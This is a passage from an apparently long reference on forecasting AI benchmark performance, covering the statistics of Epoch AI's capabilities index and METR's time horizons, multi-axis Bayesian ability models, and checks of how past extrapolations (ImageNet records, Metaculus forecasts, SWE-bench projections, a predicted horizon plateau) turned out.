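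The same formula can forecast scores on a particular test. GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*. At that ability, the curves predict scores of 99% on ARC-AGI and 84% on WeirdML. An expected score of 95% on WeirdML requires an ability of about 182, which the frontier would reach in late 2027 if it rose 14 points a year. This assumes that the change of method in November left the scale nearly unchanged.

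Because the forecast of ability is uncertain and the curve from ability to score is nonlinear, the forecaster has to convert each possible ability to a score separately, then average the results. If the ability in late 2027 is equally likely to be 172 or 192, the average expected score on WeirdML is 93.6%, not the 95% expected at 182. A forecast of an actual score must also include the benchmark's noise. If the test has faulty questions, the ceiling needs the correction described earlier.

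### Carrying the posterior into the trend

Epoch AI uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumption about how ability relates to release date, organisation or computing power. The index therefore contains no trend, and a forecaster has to fit one afterwards. The simplest way is to draw a line through the published abilities, but that treats them as exact. The full posterior allows a better method:

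1. Take one posterior draw, which contains an ability for every system and a slope and difficulty for every benchmark.
2. Select the systems that set a record in that draw.
3. Fit a line to their abilities by release date, and draw a slope, level and scatter from the line's own posterior.
4. Extend the line to the target date, add scatter, and convert the result into a score with the benchmark parameters from the same draw.
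5. Repeat for the other draws, and report the spread of the results.

A calculation made for this reference suggests how much uncertainty the first step adds. It uses the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 in Epoch AI's September table. A least-squares line through their abilities rises by 14.2 points a year, with a 95% interval of 12.8 to 15.6. This interval leaves out the uncertainty of each ability. If all seven models released after GPT-5 were one standard deviation stronger than published, the slope would be 15.6, and if all were one standard deviation weaker, it would be 12.8. Independent errors would partly cancel and shift the slope by only about 0.8.

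The errors in the ability estimates are probably partly shared. The 13 abilities scatter around the line by 1.2 points, while independent errors of the published size would produce a scatter of about 1.4 points even if true progress were smooth. Later models were tested on many of the same hard benchmarks, so a wrong slope on one of those benchmarks shifts all their estimates together. The posterior draws contain these correlations, which are missing from the published intervals.

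The second step favours systems whose abilities were overestimated by chance, as any selection of record-setters does. This bias affects the slope of the trend less than its level if it stays about the same size over time. In its April 2026 report on whether AI progress had accelerated, Epoch AI checked for such problems by preparing the data in several ways, including using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records.

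Whether a trend is straight also depends on how the scale is spaced. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions set this spacing, as they do for IQ. The objection is sound, since a different S-shaped curve would stretch the scale differently and could bend a straight trend. This matters for claims about acceleration, but less for score forecasts, because the same curve converts abilities back to scores. The critique adds that benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure, so an acceleration that appears in both the index and METR's time horizons may come from a shared measurement problem.

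### A forecast for October 2028

The least-squares paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a line to the record-setting abilities and found a gain of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Comparing its abilities for GPT-5 (2.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81) with their index scores gives about 24 index points per unit, so the trend is about 13 points a year. The paper extends the line three years and forecasts an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which is roughly 192 on the index scale.

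To make this number easier to interpret, the paper relates ability to METR's time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The fit has an R² of 0.85. The paper forecasts a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Adding three years of progress at 0.45 or 0.67 units per year to GPT-5's ability of 2.65 gives 26,000 or 301,000 minutes, which reproduces the interval if each week has 168 hours. METR measures human working time, and in 40-hour weeks the same interval is 11 to 125 weeks. The middle rate of 0.55 gives 8 weeks of 168 hours, or 33 working weeks, so the 17-week forecast does not match the calculation that reproduces its interval. It corresponds to an ability of 4.5, which may be because the fitted line lies above GPT-5's ability.

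The reproduction also shows that the interval accounts for uncertainty in the rate but not for scatter in the relation between ability and horizon, uncertainty in the abilities, or the chance that the trend breaks. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, so the forecast extends the relation to tasks several hundred times longer.

A line with one change of slope, fitted to the paper's data, places a break in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The same procedure reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so its result is weak evidence on its own. The paper also fitted its trend to data up to September 2024, and the resulting forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year because all the later record holders were reasoning models. The paper calls September 2024 the most pessimistic start date possible for a forecast.

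About a year after the forecast, ability was still close to the trend. A rise of 13 points a year from GPT-5's release gives an ability of about 164 in September 2026, compared with 166 for GPT-6 Astra. This comparison tests only the first third of the forecast period.

### A joint model of METR's tasks

A two-stage forecast fixes the ability estimates before fitting a trend over time, whereas a joint model estimates the abilities and their trend together, so uncertainty in each carries over to the other without an extra step. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, fits a joint model to METR's results for individual tasks instead of whole-benchmark scores.

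In its own analysis, METR fits each AI system's successes and failures with a logistic curve that predicts success on a task from the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR then fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of these horizons by release date. On version 1.1 of the task set, this gives a doubling time of about four months.

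The post's model has two levels:

logit P(system m solves task i) = aᵢ × (θₘ − bᵢ)

bᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × log(human time for task i) + scatter

Here θₘ is the system's ability, bᵢ is the task's difficulty, and aᵢ is how sharply the task separates strong from weak systems. METR's analysis treats tasks of equal length as equally hard. The scatter term lets their difficulty differ, and the scatter is large enough that a sizeable share of tasks are as hard as tasks about 20 times longer normally are.

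The model lets ability depend on release date in four ways. If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, because difficulty is proportional to the logarithm of time. A quadratic curve makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially. A power law allows growth to be faster or slower than exponential, and a saturating curve levels off. The data include systems up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

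The four shapes fit about equally well. The next table gives the mean date at which each trend crosses two horizons, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. The forecasting group AI Futures associates the 125-year horizon with an AI system able to automate coding. The last column uses a stricter requirement, that the system solves 80% of all one-month tasks.

| Trend in ability | One month, 50% success | 125 years, 50% success | One month, 80% success |
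|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) | Oct 2030 (Dec 2029 – Oct 2031) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) | Jan 2029 (Dec 2027 – Aug 2030) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) | Jun 2029 (May 2028 – Feb 2031) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | almost never |

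The linear trend's dates follow from its doubling time, which has a posterior median of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1). Going from one month to 125 years is a factor of 1,500, or 10.6 doublings, which take 3.8 years. The dates predicted by the four trend shapes differ by at most ten months for the nearer threshold but by more than two and a half years for the further one. Giving all four shapes equal weight puts the probability that the horizon never reaches 125 years at nearly a quarter.

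The post also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The posterior for that date stayed close to the prior, as does the posterior for a ceiling estimated from early scores. Thomas Kwa, who works on the METR analysis, replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that some of the curve shapes would probably not fit the earlier trend. The post's author then refitted the models to all the data, which brought their ELPD-LOO scores within about three points of one another, although the older systems introduce a bend that no single smooth curve fits well.

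The post acknowledges that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats human times as exact. For many tasks, the public data give only the average time of two or three successful human attempts.

### The dispute over the 80% horizon

A horizon at 80% success can mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which a system solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The marginal horizon is the length at which it solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks. Suppose half the tasks of one length are three logits easier than average and half three logits harder. A system with an 80% chance on an average task has a 99% chance on the easier ones and 17% on the harder ones, which averages 58%. It would reach 80% overall only on much shorter tasks. At a 50% success rate, the effects of the easier and harder tasks cancel, so the two horizons are the same.

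The post gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes, so the post concludes that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly an order of magnitude. It says that switching from typical to marginal horizons delays forecasts by no more than about a year. That is roughly true for the quadratic and power-law trends, but in the post's own results the switch delays the linear trend's forecast by 20 months.

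Kwa disagreed with the claim about METR's method. METR fits each curve to all attempts at all tasks, so differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length already flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon. He considered METR's figure closer to the marginal definition. For the most recent system he discussed, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the post gave about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 for the marginal one. Kwa expected a good marginal estimate to be higher than METR's, because noise in the human times also flattens METR's curve. The post's author accepted that METR does not compute the typical horizon but doubted that its method gives the marginal one either.

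Alexander Barry, a statistician who had built his own Bayesian version for METR and now leads Epoch AI's work on the index, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right quantity. His model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for the leading systems. He suspected that the difference came from tasks that no one had finished, whose human times are estimates. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured time. The post's model treats errors in the estimates as real differences in difficulty, which widens the scatter and shortens the marginal horizon. Barry calculated the horizon only for tasks with measured times.

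Two Bayesian models with the same definition of the 80% horizon give estimates that differ by about a factor of ten, partly because they used different versions of the data. Most of the difference comes from how noisy the human times are assumed to be. More AI results would do little to resolve this, but more human attempts at long tasks would help. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to the assumed noise, so it is the safer basis for a forecast.

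### One ability or four

Ability forecasts summarise each system with one number, but a system can be much stronger in one field than another. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index. Claude Fable 5.1, which was behind Astra overall, led in software with 167. At 14 points a year, Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. Its single ability measure explains much of the variation in scores on well-covered benchmarks (an average R² of 0.81 on those with more than 40 scores), but Claude models do better than it predicts on a coding test and worse on a test of locating photographs. A forecast for a specialised benchmark can therefore be off by months even if the overall trend is right.

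The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tested the assumption more directly in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). It gave every system four abilities and added nine groups of humans, from average people to committees of domain experts. The lab had a specific reason to doubt a single scale. Most people solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI puzzles and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems do the opposite. The expected score is

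g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Here g is the score from guessing, θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's weights on them, and d is its difficulty. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each: Fluid Intelligence (abstract puzzles), Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, Agentic Capabilities (long tasks) and Legacy QA (older question-answering tests).

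On scores left out of the fit, the four-axis model beat a one-axis model by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33. This is strong evidence against a single ability. However, the comparison includes humans, who fit worst on a scale shared with AI systems, so the gain is probably smaller among AI systems alone.

Estimating the extra axes requires information that the scores do not contain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on two different sets of axes. The lab added two priors. One requires experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, and committees to be at least as good as their members. The other favors estimates in which each release in a model family improves on the last, with larger improvements after longer gaps,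 but the data can override it. With both priors, all ten runs found the same axes, but they still disagreed when the model had only three axes.

The ten runs agreed on the axes but not on the positions of the human groups. Six runs put the groups in one position, and the other four put them, on average, 2.7 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 1.6 units higher on Legacy QA. The two solutions fit the scores equally well but give different forecasts, because the lab extends the record in each posterior draw at its recent rate, measured over a year and a half, until it passes a human group.

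| | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence, late August 2026 | best AI systems above the average human | best AI systems still below the average human |
| Agentic Capabilities | best AI systems pass committees of experts by mid-2027 | best AI systems soon pass every human group |

A chain that cannot move between the two solutions stays near the one it reaches first, so the number of chains at each solution depends on starting points as well as posterior probability. The 60% majority therefore does not imply a 60% probability for that solution. The majority's intervals alone leave out this uncertainty, and the lab gives the minority's dates separately. The two solutions place the humans and 18 older or small models differently, but the positions of the leading AI systems hardly change. A forecast of AI benchmark scores is therefore safer than a date for passing experts.

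The forecasts also depend partly on the priors. No leading system of 2026 has taken the older tests that define Legacy QA, so estimates of their abilities on that axis rest mostly on the assumption that newer releases are better. The lab therefore left the axis out of its forecasts. On the other axes, its checks showed that the predictive intervals for scores were wider than necessary, whereas the usual problem is that they are too narrow. However, those checks covered scores the model had already used, and the lab has not yet fitted the model to an older snapshot of the data to see whether its forecasts came true.

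Even an accurate forecast of ability describes benchmark performance, not usefulness. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from the organisation's work. Epoch AI reports that none met its standard for an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two models at the top of its index.

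## How past extrapolations turned out

Nobody published the Bayesian extrapolation of the ImageNet contest results in 2017, so its error is reconstructed in hindsight. Forecasts published before the outcome was known are a fairer test. Few are Bayesian. Most come from least-squares or similar fits, and some from the pooled judgement of many people.

### The ImageNet plateau of 2017

The best top-1 accuracy on ImageNet passed 90% in March 2020. In 2017 it had been near 80%, and the yearly gain in the ImageNet contest's top-5 score had shrunk to less than a point, so someone who plotted accuracy against time could easily have concluded that the record would level off a little above 80%. Top-1 error more than halved in the five years after this apparent plateau, falling about 15% a year.

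Extending the straight line in log error would have given a far too optimistic forecast, since top-5 error in 2022 was 3.5 times the line's median forecast. Another reading of the same benchmark for the same year was far too pessimistic.

The plateau reading failed partly because the contest had held the training data fixed at about 1.2 million labelled images. Clark (2021) reported in a newsletter issue, *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, that Google had set a new ImageNet record by scaling up vision transformers (a type of neural network) and training on 3 billion images, about 2,500 times as many as in the contest. The leaderboards behind the earlier table of records do not show this result as a record. A curve fitted to the contest results could not have accounted for that change in training data. Extra data is only part of the explanation, however, because models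 trained only on the benchmark's own images have since reached about 86%.

### What forecasters expected of ImageNet

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus. Two questions were about the best top-1 accuracy on ImageNet at a future date.

| Date asked about | Forecasters | Community median | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2021 | 74 | 86.57% | 86.78% | 0.2 points too low |
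| 14 January 2022 | 48 | 87% | 88.3% | 1.3 points too low |

The Metaculus question for June closed in February 2021, four months ahead, and the result fell within the middle half of the community's forecast (86.46% to 87.05%). For January, forecast roughly a year ahead, the middle half of Metaculus's own combined forecast ran from 86.5% to 87.6%, and the result was at the 92nd percentile of that forecast. The community expected the record to rise by 0.4 points between the two dates, but it rose by 1.5.

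Both results are below the leaderboard figures, such as the 89.2% that OpenCodePapers lists for February 2021, probably because the questions counted only models trained without extra data.

On a related question, forecasters predicted the June 2021 value of an index of image-classification performance, which turned out to be 120.9. They started close to that value, but their median drifted down to 115.5 by the time the question closed, presumably because no new results had appeared.

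In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They did only slightly better than chance, and worse than on the average Metaculus question with a numerical answer.

The following count, made for this reference, compares the result of each of the 32 benchmark questions among the 69 with the middle half of Metaculus's combined forecast at closing. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about 16 results would have fallen inside the middle half and eight on each side.

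| Questions about | Better than the middle half | Inside | Worse than the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| January 2022 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| February 2023 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 15 | 10 | 7 |

On the questions with the nearest deadlines, forecasters mostly expected no change in the record. For SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the middle half of the June 2021 forecast was only 0.04 points wide. A record can only stay the same or improve, so a forecast close to the current record can hardly miss except by underestimating progress.

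On the longest-range questions, by contrast, three of the four disappointing results in February 2023 were on benchmarks whose record had not changed since the tournament last asked about them. The SQuAD 2.0 record was 90.94% on all three dates, while the median forecast for 2023 was 91.85%. Researchers had probably moved on to other benchmarks. The 32 questions cover only 13 benchmarks and indices, so they provide far fewer than 32 independent tests.

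Recorded results can also differ between sources. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021) shows a result of 121.13 for January 2022, but the figures used in the count give 123.71. The community forecast of 124 was almost three points too high by the first result and nearly exact by the second. Both results lie inside the middle half of the forecast, so the count does not change.

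### Predicting scores from computing power

Epoch AI, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), back-tested forecasts that put computing power on the horizontal axis. The data were 36 language models of 11 designs, whose training computation spanned five orders of magnitude, and their scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench (a large collection of varied tasks). The method has four steps:

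1. Use a published scaling law to estimate each model's loss, its average error in predicting text, from its size and the amount of its training data.
2. Convert the loss into "scaled compute", the computation that would reach the same loss with the best balance of model size and data.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to benchmark score against scaled compute, leaving out the models with the most.
4. Compare the curve's extension with the scores of the models left out.

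Forecasts of overall scores missed by an average of 6 percentage points when extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computation, and by more over larger increases. Single tasks were harder to predict than averages over many tasks. More than half of the single-task forecasts had an error below 10%, but a few had much larger errors, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Steep rises were also hard to predict from the scores of weak models alone, so the forecasts needed data from models that had already made some progress.

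These extrapolations are ordinary curve fits, not Bayesian ones. Epoch AI also published an open forecast that BIG-Bench scores would pass the human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations of scaled compute, with a 90% chance by 5 × 10²⁶, about eight times as much.

The back-test is easier than a real forecast in one respect. It held out the largest models rather than the latest, so the fitted data could include models newer than those being predicted. Forecasting a date also requires predicting how fast computation will grow and how much methods will improve.

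### Six routes to an agent forecast

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared forecasts based on computing power with forecasts based on release dates. Each kind had three versions. The direct version fitted an S-shaped curve from the input to the benchmark score. The other two first fitted a straight line from the input to a measure of general ability, then an S-shaped curve from ability to score. One measured ability by Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and the other by the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

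The six versions were tested on 38 models and six benchmarks. The models were sorted by release date into four groups. Each version was fitted to the first group to forecast the second, then to the first two to forecast the third, and finally to the first three to forecast the fourth. The table gives the root mean squared error for the record-setting models, in percentage points.

| Ability measure | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
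|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Combining release date with an ability measure worked best, which gives some support to the ability-based forecasts in the previous section. But each test period included only a few record-setting models, and some periods lasted only two months, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 means little. Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer periods.

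The published forecasts used release date and Elo because both are public for nearly all leading models. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and Cybench, a test of cybersecurity, each have two forecasts. One assumes a simple set-up, in which the model gets basic tools and a limited number of steps. The other is for the best set-ups on public leaderboards. There were no leaderboard results for RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research on which human experts average 1. The 95% intervals come from refitting the curves to 10,000 resampled datasets.

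| Benchmark | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best set-up | Date of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best set-up. At the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting 80% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified for their strongest models. The forecast of 87% was six or seven points too high, which is about the error that the back-tests suggested. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might instead be faster than forecast, because they fitted almost all their curves to models that came before systems were trained to reason at length.

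The forecasts for the simple set-up are hard to check, because checking them requires someone to run new models with the same tools and limits. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the simple set-up solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public set-up solved 62.2%. That 29-point gap is larger than any error in the back-tests, so a forecast for an agent benchmark is of little use unless it specifies the set-up.

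### Boundaries fitted to one period and tested on the next

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, forecast a boundary instead of a record. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of training computation. With z for the logarithm of that computation, the boundary is

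q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

The boundary starts near y₀ and levels off at a ceiling of y₀ + L. Zhang and colleagues fitted it by quantile regression, which penalises a curve much more for passing below a point than for passing above it. The method is not Bayesian and gives no distribution for the ceiling.

One study divided open-weight models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. If the boundary stays valid, 98% of the new models should fall below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two points of that. The exceptions were MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) and, to a lesser extent, IFEval (following instructions), where too many new models beat the boundary. The error averaged 2.2 points over all benchmarks and periods, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored computation and 2.4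 for a more flexible curve.

An error within two points is a weaker result than it seems. A boundary so high that no model beats it has an error of +2 points, so a boundary that is too high can never fail this test. An error of −2 means 4% of models beat the boundary, twice the intended share. The test also covers only the next few months, and only amounts of computation found in both periods. It therefore shows that the boundary is fairly stable in the short term, but not that its ceiling is right.

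Using a separate statistical model that includes newer releases, Zhang and colleagues estimated the highest score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach. On MATH Level 5, it rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data, so a ceiling fitted to the early scores would have been useless. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%. They also tested 2,400 further models released between April 2024 and March 2026 and found that the old boundaries still mostly held, with mathematics again the main exception.

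### The predicted plateau in time horizons

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 systems, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve forecasts a plateau, which later results have already tested. The paper puts the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025 but gives no interval around that date.

GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's midpoint, when the curve was already above half its ceiling. The curve's mean squared error over 15 systems is 27, so it misses no system by more than about 20 minutes. The ceiling must therefore be less than about twice GPT-5's horizon. METR's January 2026 table, which uses a revised set of tasks, gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. On that scale, the curve levels off below roughly seven hours.

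Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 systems, has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes according to *How to game the METR plot*. The 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is compatible with both a plateau and continued growth. Two other models have horizons well above the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, released the month the paper appeared, has a horizon of about 12 hours according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR estimates a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and considers its current tasks unreliable beyond that point.

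Astral Codex Ten ranked the paper first in a mock hall of fame for people who predicted a plateau too early, ahead of forecasts of solar power and birth rates. The post accepts that all exponential growth must eventually slow, but argues that the slowdown need not begin when someone happens to fit a curve. It says anyone who predicts a plateau should either model what drives progress or accept Lindy's law. In this paper's case, the results of later models support the post.

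The best defence of the paper is that it aimed "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecast was. It was right about that fragility, because the data could not rule out either outcome.

Ge and colleagues wrote their second model, the one with separate curves for base ability and reasoning, as

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The model's midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The paper fits the model with Stan, a program for Bayesian models, using a wide normal prior for each parameter, but doesn't report a posterior interval for either midpoint. The model's plateau depends on there being no further breakthrough as large as reasoning.

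This second curve was already too low when Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026, before its plateau was due. The curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and the exponential forecast was also too low. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, a doubling every seven months gives about 6.5 hours in February and 10.5 hours in July, and Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded both.

The February version of the paper described its view as "a competing hypothesis", but the machine learning conference ICML lists the paper under a later, firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The early data did not support a claim that firm, and the growth that followed was faster than METR's exponential.

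### When the trend was too slow

Nine months after the study that found the seven-month doubling time, METR (2026) reported that horizons had grown about sixfold. The old trend implied growth by a factor of 2.4 over that time. In the same note, one of the study's main authors warns that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up in general. It used four measures: its capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure by least squares, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that bend upwards. It fitted them to data up to a cut-off date, measured their errors on releases in the following six months, then added one release to the data and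 repeated the process.

The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, the single line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML suits recent training methods less because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models. On the other three measures, several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well as the pair of lines, so this comparison cannot establish the rate of growth.

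The pair of lines succeeded with the help of hindsight, because a forecaster in the summer of 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to. The test is good evidence that progress on three measures outpaced a single straight line, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change from the scores.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics test, neared the maximum even faster. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the one problem no AI system had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

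A calculation made for this reference shows how surprising this would have been. About 40% of the original problems had errors, so a score of 5% corresponds to about 8% on the problems without errors. Going from 8% to 97.6% is an increase of 6.1 logits. Suppose a forecaster in July 2025 had expected ability to rise 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale and had used the slope from another benchmark.

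| Slope borrowed from | Logits gained per year | Time to reach 97.6% |
|---|---|---|
| WeirdML (0.08) | 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| ARC-AGI (0.21) | 2.9 | 2.1 years |
| Actual | 5.2 | 1.2 years |

Ability rose by about 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the assumed pace, so almost all of the error would have come from the slope. A score of 5% gives a forecaster very little evidence about the slope, for the same reason that early scores give little evidence about a ceiling.

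### Distance, dates and the number of cases

The next table puts the forecasts with a clear numerical outcome in order of distance.

| Quantity | Method | Distance | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR horizon, February 2026 | logistic, least squares | 3 months | below 7 hours | about 12 hours |
| ImageNet top-1, June 2021 | pooled judgement | 4 months | 86.57% | 86.78% |
| Growth in METR horizon | exponential, least squares | 9 months | 2.4-fold | about 6-fold |
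| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | date to Elo to score | 10 months | 87% | about 80% |
| ImageNet top-1, January 2022 | pooled judgement | about a year | 87% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet top-5 error, 2020 | Bayesian log-error line, reconstructed | 3 years | 0.62% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet top-5 error, 2022 | Bayesian log-error line, reconstructed | 5 years | 0.28% | 0.98% |

For any one method, errors tend to grow as it extrapolates further. The log-error line was off by a factor of 1.9 after three years and 3.5 after five, the community's ImageNet forecast was worse for the later date, and the errors in Epoch AI's computing-power test rose with the length of the extrapolation. Prieto, however, found no clear loss of accuracy on tournament questions that took about two years to resolve, compared with those that resolved within a year. Under his measure, forecasters can score better by widening their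 intervals for distant dates, so a larger miss need not mean a worse score.

Across methods, how far ahead a forecast reaches explains much less of its error. The logistic curve for METR's time horizons failed within three months because it assumed a ceiling just above the latest results. Choosing the wrong curve caused more error there than forecasting years further ahead did elsewhere.

Scores look easier to forecast than saturation dates. A test score has to lie between 0% and 100%, while saturation can be decades away or never happen. Pimpale and colleagues' intervals for saturation dates ranged in width from about two years for SWE-bench Verified to almost eight for RE-Bench. Dates are also less certain near the top of the curve, where scores barely move. On a test with WeirdML's slope, and with ability rising 14 points a year, a score two points below the forecast means a delay of about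 one month if the forecast is 50%, two months at 90% and six months at 97%.

However, there is little evidence on how accurate forecast dates are. The marathon forecasts discussed earlier missed by at least four years, but they concern running. Among AI benchmarks, FrontierMath Tier 4 is the clearest case with a known saturation date, and the forecasts for it in the table above are reconstructions.

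Too few cases have resolved to check whether anyone's intervals are accurate. Downey and Slavitt's ten data-science competitions are the only group of resolved Bayesian record forecasts discussed here, and seven of the ten results fell inside the 90% interval. With n independent forecasts, the share that falls inside an accurate 90% interval has a standard error of 0.3/√n. It therefore takes 36 forecasts before a method with a real coverage of 80% would typically fall two standard errors below the claimed 90%. The Metaculus tournament covers only 13 benchmarks, and the ImageNet contests cover one.
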